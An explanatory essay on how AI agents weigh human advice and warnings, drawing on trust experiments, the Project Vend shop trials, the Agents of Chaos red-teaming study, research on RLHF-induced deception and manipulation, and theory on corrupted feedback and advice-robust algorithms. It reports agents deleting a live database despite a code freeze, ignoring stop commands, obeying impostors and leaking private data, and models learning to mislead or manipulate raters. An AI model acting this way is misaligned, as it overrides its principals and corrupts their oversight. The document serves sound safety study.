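| Model | All three decisions right | Chose to learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
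| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

At least one current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can weigh a partner's record against costs almost perfectly when it has all the numbers. The other six models often paid for tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to test anyone, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free, because their results could not have led to a better decision.

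Other tests cost more than they saved. In one scenario, a team could pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague's work, but the test would reduce its later losses by only 0.046 on average. All the models except Sol bought it. Gemini then made the best choices for the rest of the scenario, so anyone who looked only at its later decisions would not have noticed that it had overpaid for the test.

Models could respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose too much protection. In a scenario about contracts, the cheapest policy was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the incentive contract after a success and a more protective one, with a guarantee, after a failure. Both would have passed a test that checked only whether they became more careful after a failure.

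In one of the 15 learning scenarios, two advisers recommend different routes, and the model can either reserve both routes or rely on one particular adviser. Relying on one adviser costs less over all three decisions (8.681, against 9.282 for reserving both), because the model learns whether that adviser was right and can use this in the next two decisions. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected immediate cost (1.837 against 1.860), but the model learns only that at least one route worked. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. An agent that abandons every action its adviser warns about has the same problem, since it never finds out which warnings were right.

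In seven cases, Chu and Huang offered Sonnet the same kind of information in two forms, as a by-product of ordinary work and as an audit it could buy. Sonnet bought the audit every time and never chose the by-product. It seems to have identified a chance to learn when the option was labelled as a check, but not when it had to work out what a choice would reveal.

Chu and Huang tested whether models do better when someone calculates the partner's reliability for them. In 24 scenarios, they gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. So a developer who writes "this engineer is right 80% of the time" into an agent's context may not get better decisions.

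In one experiment, most models given explicit odds checked their partners too much, while in the other, agents that received persuasive text from an unknown adviser checked too little. The models and tasks differed, and Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so the contrast is suggestive at best. But it counts against describing language models as generally too trusting or too suspicious.

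### Human experts and algorithms

An agent may also give the same advice different weight depending on who offers it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares what models say about human experts with how the models act. In mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks that included diagnosing a disease and recommending music. Every model's average rating was higher for the human, by 5 to 31 points.

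The models then saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the real outcomes, and had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a perfect judge would have bet on the human half the time. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, choosing it in about 70% of bets on students' performance and on whether offenders would reoffend. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the bias came from the labels.

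Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, and the pattern largely disappeared or reversed. The new models' average ratings for humans and algorithms were nearly equal, but they rated the algorithm higher more often than the human. They also bet much more accurately. According to the paper's statistical model, one of the smaller models in 2024 would bet on the human when the human was better only about 31% of the time, compared with 93% in 2026. The bets may still slightly favor algorithms, but the evidence is just short of statistical significance.

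Asking an agent how much it trusts its human advisers is a poor way to predict how it will treat them, and a measurement made on one generation of models may not apply to the next. The effect of labelling a source as human or AI may also depend on the task. Chu and Huang cite a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which language models, like people, put more trust in identical content when its label named a human author rather than an AI.

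### Competence, kindness and motive

Psychologists often divide a person's trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (whether they wish you well) and integrity. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, varied these three qualities in descriptions of people and asked five models how far to trust them. The questions included how much to lend a business owner and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. A thousand human participants answered the same questions.

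Models and humans both gave higher ratings to people described as more competent, kind or honest, but the models reacted more strongly. In a scenario about a senior manager, describing the manager as high rather than low in competence raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average and the humans' by 1.57. The models also treated the three qualities more separately. Humans tended to assume that a competent person was also kind and honest, and the models did this much less.

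Keeping the qualities separate should help an agent judge warnings, because engineers can be right or wrong about a database whether they are kind or rude. But the models responded to the words in a description, and Lerman and Dover found that they gave explicit signs of kindness more weight than people did, sometimes in the person's favour and sometimes against. An agent that judges its advisers in this way could trust a warning more because it is politely worded, or because the engineer's profile calls her "highly experienced", although her track record would be better evidence.

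Some models also responded to gender and age, which should be irrelevant. Most recommended loans about $5,000 larger for men than for women, and several gave older people more in the loan and donation scenarios. The human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases. None of the scenarios involved a warning, so it is unknown whether an agent would weigh a warning differently depending on the sender's name. Designers could easily test this by sending identical warnings under different names.

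An adviser's motives matter as well as her character. A salesperson's praise for a product is weaker evidence than the same praise from a customer with nothing to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take such motives into account, and found a basic sensitivity to what others stand to gain. According to Robinson and colleagues' summary of the results, the models could come close to ideal judgement in controlled settings but did worse with realistic material such as online advertising. Making the speaker's motives more prominent helped, according to Chu and Huang.

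In the deployment case, an agent may allow for the engineer's fear of being blamed for an outage if its instructions mention that fear, but may fail to infer it from her messages. Mentioning it could also make the agent reject good advice along with bad, as the reminder did in Robinson and colleagues' experiment.

### Stubborn and easily shaken

Agents usually receive a warning after they have made a plan, so it matters how readily they revise it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They then told it another language model's answer and accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the second model, so they could make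 it agree or disagree and set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others, which erased the model's memory of it in a way that is impossible with people. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it, even though the answer contained no new information.

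The same models overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer:

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 87.5%. Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' actual changes in confidence with calculations like these and found that the models gave much more weight to opposing than to supporting advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed both tendencies, but all these models are now old.

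The two tendencies have opposite effects, so an agent's response to a warning could depend on details unrelated to the danger. An agent that can see its own plan to delete the table may stick to it, while one whose plan is no longer in its context may give way to a weak objection. The models were tested on questions about latitude, where a wrong answer does no harm, so they may not respond the same way when the decision is whether to delete a database. Still, almost every agent works with its earlier steps in view, and that is the condition in which the models tended to stick to their answers.

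### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or please them at the expense of accuracy. Robinson and colleagues suggest that it may explain why their agents trusted bad advice, and that it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. A 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues used this method to train models to follow instructions. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree even when they are wrong.

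Robinson and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2024, and ELEPHANT, a 2026 test for what Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If this holds for agents, making an agent friendlier may also make it easier to persuade.

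Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the results of the advice experiments. The term usually describes a model trying to please its user, but the bad advice came from an outside adviser in Robinson and colleagues' tasks and from another language model in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, so agreeing with it wouldn't obviously please the user. Training may have taught the models to defer to any confident speaker, but this is a guess. Presenting the same suggestion once from the user and once from a stranger would help test it. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why the models resisted changing answers they could see.

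Sycophancy can look like good behaviour when the advice is a warning. An agent that stops whenever its user objects will heed every correct warning she gives. But it will carry on just as readily if she then types "Actually, it's fine, carry on", even if it has found signs that the table is live. To distinguish deference from judgement, a test has to include advice to continue when the agent has good evidence of danger.

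### Warnings that agents ignored

Agents have also acted against explicit human instructions when following them would have prevented damage. In July 2025, a Replit agent apparently deleted a live database despite a code freeze and instructions to wait for approval. These were commands, but they also served as a warning, since teams freeze code when changes are risky. Waiting would have done little harm, while the deletion put live data at risk. The agent should have stopped even if it treated the freeze purely as evidence, so this is a clear case of under-reliance.

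The incident doesn't show why the agent went ahead. It may have lost the instruction from its context, or it may have still had the instruction but given it too little weight. These failures need different remedies, because improving the agent's judgement won't help if the instruction is no longer in its context.

The case of Summer Yue and her emails may involve both. The loss of her original instruction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she typed stop commands. The software may not have passed the commands on until the agent had finished its current batch of work. Or the agent may have received them in time but, with its half-finished plan in its context, given them too little weight, as Kumaran and colleagues' results might suggest. Records of what was in the agent's context at each step would show which happened.

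## Advisers who mislead, are impersonated or are manipulated

Even when an agent receives a warning in time and weighs it sensibly, the warning may be wrong or dishonest. A remedy for one kind of bad adviser can be useless against another. For example, a login check may stop an impostor but not an engineer who has confused two tables.

| Cause | In the deployment case | What could expose it | What wouldn't |
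|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The engineer confuses two tables with similar names | Checking the table she means | Checking her identity |
| Her own interests | She will take the blame for an outage but not for a delay | Comparing her warnings with what happened | Asking whether she is sure |
| Impersonation | An intruder uses her account | Phoning her | Asking the same account |
| Outside pressure | Her manager tells her to approve a risky release | Asking someone the manager can't influence | Checking her identity |
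| Manipulation by the system | The agent's summaries leave out signs of danger | Having her read the raw logs | Asking her more often |

In the last three cases the adviser is compromised, meaning that messages in her name serve someone or something else's ends.

An adviser's record is a fair guide to how often she will make honest errors, because that rate probably stays similar from month to month, but it is much less useful once she is compromised. An intruder who steals the account of an engineer with two hundred good warnings also gains the trust she earned, and can wait to send a false warning until it would do the most damage.

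### An adviser who always wants more caution

An engineer who fears blame for an outage may want slightly more caution than the company does. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of conflict in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call communication in this setting cheap talk, because sending a message takes no money or effort and the listener can't check it.

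Suppose the right level of caution for a task lies somewhere between 0 (go ahead at once) and 1 (stop completely), and every level is equally likely. Only the engineer knows the right level. The agent aims to match it, while the engineer aims for a level 0.05 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level it aims for.

The engineer can't credibly report the exact number. If the agent took her figures at face value, she would add 0.05 to them. If it learned to subtract 0.05, she would add 0.10, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that only vague messages remain credible, each covering a range of levels. With these figures there can be at most three:

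| Her message | Right level of caution | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate warning | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Strong warning | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The agent responds to each message by choosing the middle of the range that message covers. Each cut-off must therefore fall where the adviser is indifferent between the messages on either side. A mild warning produces a level of 0.07 and a moderate one 0.30, so she is indifferent when she wants about 0.18, halfway between them. She wants that level when the right level is 0.13, so 0.13 is the cut-off between mild and moderate warnings.

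The same condition holds at every cut-off, so each range is wider than the one below it by four times her bias, or 0.2. The three ranges are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, which adds up to 1. Four ranges wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would add up to 1.2.

Her strong warnings are her least precise messages because they cover more than half of all cases. She would describe a fairly risky task and a disastrous one in the same way, so the agent can't tell them apart. For a manager who wants 0.05 *less* caution, perhaps to meet a deadline, the table is reversed, with all-clears the vaguest of his messages and warnings the most informative.

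An adviser with a larger bias can convey less information. In the next table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. It would be 0.29 with no advice.

| Extra caution she wants | Most messages that can be credible | Agent's typical error with her advice | Error if she sets the level herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | At most 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | At most 0.05 |
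| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | At most 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | At most 0.25 |

In every row, the agent would do better to let her set the level than to ask for her advice and decide for itself. When she decides, she has no reason to distort what she knows, so her bias still affects the outcome but vague advice does not. This favors giving a slightly biased expert control instead of an advisory role. The argument is weaker if the agent has good information of its own, and it fails badly if the person might be an impostor, because the impostor would then have control.

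The model also assumes that the agent knows which way the adviser leans and by how much, and many real warnings are not cheap talk. The agent can check a claim such as "A colleague moved the orders into that table this morning", and an engineer who expects to advise the agent again next week has a reason not to be caught exaggerating.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

A company could try to make honesty pay. A scoring rule rewards an adviser according to the probability she stated and what then happened. The best known is the quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose the engineer says that the chance of an outage is *q*, and the company pays her:

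payment = $1,000 × (1 − (*q* − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if there is an outage and 0 if there isn't. If she believes the chance is *p*, stating *q* instead costs her $1,000 × (*q* − *p*)² on average. This is zero only when *q* = *p*, so if nothing else is at stake, she does best by stating her true belief.

But she may also care what the agent does with her answer. Suppose the agent pauses whenever she puts the chance of an outage at 2% or more, and that a pause is worth $50 to her because it spares her a nervous evening. Saying 2% costs her an average of 10 cents if she believes the chance is 1%, and only 40 cents even if she is certain that the change is harmless, so she will say at least 2% every time.

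No fixed payment solves the problem in every case, because the closer her belief is to the threshold, the less it costs her to cross it. To stop her from reporting 2% when she believes the chance is 1%, the company would have to multiply the payment by 500, to $500,000. If she believed the chance was 1.9%, it would have to pay $50 million.

The company could instead charge her $50 for every pause she causes, which would exactly offset what the pause is worth to her. But the company would have to know that value. If a pause were worth only $5 to her, the charge would discourage her from giving warnings she believed in.

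The company also can't score the warnings that the agent heeds, because nobody learns how an abandoned change would have turned out. If the company pays the adviser nothing for abandoned changes, she has a reason to play down danger so that changes go ahead. If it pays her in full for them, she can collect the money by always warning.

Scoring rules suit advisers who are indifferent to the decision, such as outside forecasters. They help little with an engineer who will be affected by the result, and they don't help at all against an intruder, who doesn't expect to collect the payments.

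### A shop that was too agreeable

People have already misled agents that handle real goods and money. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had a version of Claude run it for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic.

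A customer who suggests a discount is an adviser who clearly stands to gain from the advice. Claudius issued many discount codes and gave away some items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

Claudius did no better with good advice. One customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for a drink employees could take free from the fridge next door, but Claudius changed nothing. When another questioned an employee discount in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius praised the point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It agreed with almost everyone during the conversation, but its agreement had little to do with whether their advice affected what it did afterwards.

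According to a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must research prices before quoting them had largely eliminated the weeks of losses by December. Anthropic had also added an AI manager to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same blind spots.

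Staff continued to mislead the agent, Claudius. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

The agents also acted on a correct warning. An employee proposed that the shop sign a contract to trade onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the deal. As in the broken-leg case, a person supplied one decisive fact that the agents had missed. But this is weak evidence that the agents could judge advice, because they had accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and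 would probably have accepted an invented law too.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, so they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic later handed the shop over to *Wall Street Journal* reporters for a tougher test. Apparently during that test, journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

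The losses in these trials were small, and most of the people were trying to make the agent fail. Ordinary customers would presumably try less hard, but some would have more to gain. The sums at stake are also growing. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has given another Claude-based agent $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees.

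### Agents that obeyed strangers

The shop's customers mostly misled the agent about facts and prices. In other cases, people have used powers that belonged to someone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them misbehave.

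| Who spoke to the agent | What it did | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| A person with no authority over it | Handed over details of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him | Other people's privacy |
| Someone posing as its owner | Deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access | The owner's control of the agent |
| Someone posing as its owner | Emailed a false accusation against a named person to its whole contact list | That person's reputation |
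| A researcher whose privacy it had violated | Deleted records, agreed to leave the shared server and stopped answering other people | Service to everybody else |

The agent that deleted its own files had earlier refused requests from the same person and recognised an attempt to impersonate the owner. The person later deceived it in a separate conversation, where it had no access to its earlier suspicions. An agent can judge an adviser correctly in one channel and still be deceived in another if it can't access its earlier judgement there.

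The last row is a case of pressure rather than deception. The agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. His complaint was justified, and offering to remove his name was a reasonable response. But he rejected each remedy as inadequate, and the agent kept offering larger ones. It refused only to delete its entire memory. For more than an hour it promised to leave, but when its owner told it that it could stay, it agreed at once.

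Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents have no reliable model of whom they serve and who else their actions affect. By default, they tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. A genuine warning is often urgent and forceful, so teaching an agent to distrust those qualities would also make it slower to heed the engineer.

The study was designed to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. The agents refused many harmful requests, including several attempts to make them spread malicious messages, and some researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents ran on different models, from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the cases provide little evidence about how the models compare.

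### Right for the wrong reason

In the apparent success most relevant to warnings, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and warned them that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The warning was false, and both agents rejected it. To make sure, they messaged the owner's chat account, which the researcher had claimed was stolen. The reply said the account still belonged to the owner, and the agents treated the matter as settled.

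The reply told them nothing, because a thief would have given the same answer. If an agent thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance that the account was stolen, it should have thought so afterwards as well:

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

The two 1s are the probabilities of getting that reply with a thief and without one. Each agent also counted the other's agreement as support, but both relied on the same account, so the second opinion added no evidence either.

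If the warning had been true, the agents would have ignored the real owner and kept obeying the thief. They also rejected the other proofs of identity that the researcher offered, because he controlled those proofs. Their suspicion was reasonable, but it would have left a real owner who had lost his accounts with no way to regain their trust. The agents needed a means of contact that neither the sender nor a thief in the chat account controlled.

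Even a perfect identity check would not detect pressure on the adviser. In all these cases, people deceived or pressured the agent itself rather than threatening or bribing a genuine adviser. If the engineer's manager orders her to approve a risky release, the approval comes from her account and in her usual style, and a phone call would confirm that she sent it. The agent's best evidence of this pressure may be that what she says no longer fits what it can observe.

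### When approval becomes the target

The system itself can also distort the adviser's judgment, even without any plan to deceive. If designers train or reward a system according to a person's approval, they reward anything that raises it, including changes to what that person sees and believes.

Suppose an agent earns a point whenever the engineer approves one of its plans, and one plan in five is dangerous. At first, the agent reports its doubts in full. The engineer approves 95% of the safe plans and 20% of the dangerous ones, or 80% overall. The agent's training then happens to favour summaries that leave out the doubts. She now approves 99% of the safe plans and 79% of the dangerous ones, or 95% overall.

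The agent's score has gone up, but its plans are no better. The share of approved plans that are dangerous has risen from 5% to about 17%, so her approval is now much weaker evidence that a plan is safe. If the agent still treats it as strong evidence, it has misled itself as well as her. These figures are invented to illustrate why the number of approvals is a bad measure of success.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) relates such problems to Goodhart's law, the idea, roughly, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

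In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained language models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. The training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a text and by 18% on programming problems, although nobody had asked the models to mislead. People with more time, or with tools to test the programs, might have caught more of the errors.

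In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users when this earned higher ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with the rest, so tests on typical users would miss the problem. However, the simulated users were language models, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce manipulation, but not how common it is.

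In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and later said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This shows that ratings can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, but not that the model made its users worse judges. None of these examples follows one adviser who works with the same system for months.

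### Feedback the system can't trust

If a system's actions can distort the feedback it learns from, it might try to correct for the distortion. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how hard this is. The paper distinguishes the true reward in each state from the reward the system observes. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. The corruption could come from a broken sensor, a software bug, or a supervisor who has been deceived or improperly influenced.

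No method works well without some limit on what the corruption can look like. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. A state truly worth 0.9 in the first world is worth 0.1 in the second, but corruption in the second makes the observed rewards the same in both. Whatever the system does over 1,000 rounds, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1,000, so if it earns 900 in one, it earns 100 in the other. For the engineer's agent, her praise might be sincere in one world, while in the other the agent's summaries might have misled her so badly that she praises exactly the wrong plans.

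Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, most states are good, and the system can never get trapped. They consider a system that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, so it doesn't pursue corrupt reward for its own sake. In some sets of worlds, it can still lose as much as a system that simply pursues observed reward. With ten risky states, either system can lose 90% of the reward available per round. Knowing that an adviser may be corrupted therefore helps a system little if it can't find out in which states this happens.

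This problem arises because the system receives feedback about each state only while it is in that state, so if a state produces falsely positive feedback, nothing contradicts it. To solve this, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the system learn about one state while it is in another.

Suppose two states are each worth 0 or 1, and feedback is corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary system observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true values could then be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. Now suppose an adviser rates both states twice, once from each state, and both times gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The true values must be 0 and 1, because any others would mean her feedback was corrupt in both states.

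More generally, the system can learn a state's true value if it gets feedback about that state from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states when at most *q* are corrupt. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, it needs feedback from three.

This suggests that an opinion is worth more to the deployment agent when the agent hasn't influenced it. If an engineer rates a plan after reading the agent's persuasive summary, the agent can't tell from her rating that the summary misled her. It might be able to tell from what she thought of the same kind of plan before she read the summary, or from the view of a colleague who has seen only the logs.

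The guarantee holds only if the corruption depends on where the system is, not on what the adviser is judging. If she has always misunderstood how backups work, she will misjudge them wherever the system is, and a majority vote among her opinions will repeat the mistake. The system must also be free to visit every state, including the corrupt ones, and return, so the guarantee does not cover environments with traps.

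### States the adviser would never enter

Kosoy's approach is to keep the system out of corrupt states altogether, meaning states where neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable any longer. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* extends her theory to worlds that contain such states. In an extreme case, something would have scrambled the adviser's brain so that she gave high rewards for anything.

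The change to the algorithm is small. In each hypothesis, the system replaces the corrupt states with a trap that gives zero reward. It then proceeds as before, acting alone only when the adviser might have taken the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. It no longer seeks out corrupt states for their high ratings, because it counts those ratings as zero.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about a persuasive summary. The first is that it's harmless and the engineer might write one herself. The second is that it would make her approval worthless, so she would never write one. The agent can't send the summary while both hypotheses remain plausible, so it lets her write the report. Each time she chooses a plain list of changes and doubts, the first hypothesis becomes less likely.

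This protection depends entirely on the adviser being sane while uncorrupted and never taking a step that leads to a corrupt state. Kosoy concedes that this is unrealistic for people. It also makes the theory unsuitable for Kosoy's ultimate goal of using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the adviser can already avoid any catastrophe herself.

One objection is that real corruption is gradual, so there may be no point at which the engineer stops being a reliable adviser. Suppose each of the agent's summaries makes her slightly less alert and lowers her hit rate by half a percent of its current value. She might not notice any single step, but after a hundred summaries her hit rate would fall from 80% to 48%. Careful people also pick up a little corruption in their own work, for instance by reading only sources they agree with, so a rule modeled on their caution will let some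 through.

In an online discussion, Kosoy agreed that the model is extremely simplified in this respect, but thought it was still progress. She pointed out that she had already modelled continuous corruption in a simpler setting. She expected a better theory to limit how far the system's behaviour may depart from the adviser's, and to show that corruption then builds up only slowly. For example, if the system never takes any action more than twice as often as the adviser would in the same state, it can add to the corruption in that state at most twice as fast, on average, as the adviser would.

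This answers part of the objection. Twice a small rate is still small, but an agent may take more steps in a week than the engineer takes in a year, and a slow drift can add up to a large change over that many steps. Kosoy described the idea as a direction for research, not a finished result.

Kosoy's proposal that the system must explain its plans in the adviser's diary also gives some protection against manipulation, since the system can use only explanations that the adviser might have written herself. Kosoy noted that this isn't enough, because the system could write down every argument for a plan that the adviser might have thought of, and none of the arguments against it. Each entry would be true and in the adviser's own style, but she could still reach the wrong conclusion. Kosoy hoped to strengthen the method with ideas from debate, in which someone has to argue the opposite case.

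## Designs that limit the damage from bad advice

To weigh a warning, a system must estimate how reliable the adviser is, and an intruder can suddenly make that estimate wrong. Some designs don't need the estimate because they limit how much harm any message can do, whoever sent it.

### To repair or to wait

Suppose a server develops a fault that might clear up tomorrow or last a year. The system can use a workaround that costs 1 a day, or pay 10 once to repair the fault. If it knew the fault would last 10 days or more, it would make the repair at once. If it knew the fault would clear up sooner, it would use the workaround. The system doesn't know how long the fault will last, but an engineer offers an opinion.

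In computer science's ski rental problem, a skier decides each morning whether to rent skis again or buy a pair. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first appeared in 2018) uses this problem to study advice of unknown quality. The advice in the paper comes from a machine-learning model, but the proofs don't depend on its source, so they also apply to advice from an engineer.

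They judge a rule by comparing the system's loss with the lowest possible loss. Consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the advice is right, and robustness is the highest it can be however wrong the advice is. Lower is better for both.

With no advice, the best fixed rule is to use the workaround for nine days and repair on day 10. If the fault lasts that long, the system pays 19 when it could have paid 10, or 1.9 times the best cost. A system that trusts the engineer blindly pays the best cost whenever she is right. But if she says the fault will soon clear and it lasts a year, the system pays 365 instead of 10, and the loss grows with each further day.

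Kumar and colleagues' rule lies between these extremes. The designers choose a trust parameter, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. If the engineer says that the fault will last 10 days or more, the system repairs it on day 10λ. If she says it won't, the system waits until day 10/λ to repair it. The total cost is at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if she is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if she is wrong.

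With λ at 0.5, the system repairs on day 5 or day 20, and the limits are 1.5 and 3. The actual worst cases fall slightly below these limits. If she correctly says that the fault will last, the system pays for four days of the workaround and then the repair, 14 in total instead of 10. If she wrongly says that it will clear, the system pays 29 instead of 10. The table gives the exact worst cases for several settings.

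| Rule | Repair day if told it will last | Repair day if told it won't | Worst multiple, advice right | Worst multiple, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 1 | Never | 1.0 | No limit |
| λ = 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| No advice | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

These guarantees hold however reliable the engineer is, but the designers need some idea of her reliability to choose λ well. With λ at 0.5, the average of the two worst cases is below 1.9 only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time.

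No other fixed rule avoids this trade-off. To pay no more than 14 when the fault lasts, the system has to repair by day 5. If it gets the same advice about a fault that ends on day 5, it pays 14 instead of 5, because on day 5 it can't tell the two cases apart. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, use this argument to prove that Kumar and colleagues' limits are the best possible when the repair costs much more than a day of the workaround.

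Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, allow for a malicious adviser and find a small improvement. When the engineer says that the fault will clear, their system repairs on day 10 instead of day 20. If the reassurance is false, the total cost is then at most 1.9 times the lowest possible cost, and the worst case overall falls from 2.9 to 2.8. They also prove that no fixed rule can improve on this pair of guarantees, however much advice the system receives. A page of explanation does not improve the worst case over a one-word answer, because a malicious adviser could have invented the explanation.

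The later repair day is still better when the engineer is only slightly wrong. If she expects the fault to last 9 days and it lasts 12, waiting until day 20 costs 12, while repairing on day 10 costs 19. Designers may prefer the later day if they worry mainly about honest errors, and the earlier day if they worry more about intruders.

A system can also choose its repair day at random, within limits that depend on the advice. For expensive repairs, under Kumar and colleagues' random rule with λ at 0.5, the average cost is at most about 1.27 times the lowest possible cost if the advice is right and 2.54 times if it is wrong. This guarantee assumes that nobody trying to cause losses can see the chosen day, so it wouldn't hold against an intruder who can read the system's plans.

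### Advice given as probabilities

An honest engineer might not want to give a yes or no. Suppose she thinks the fault has an 80% chance of being a glitch that will clear after one day and a 20% chance of being a failing part that will cause trouble for 30 days. Repairing at once costs 10, never repairing costs 6.8 on average, and waiting one day, then repairing on day 2 if the fault is still there, costs 3 on average. A forecast of a single number of days could never lead to this last plan, because a system that relied on it would repair either at once or not at all.

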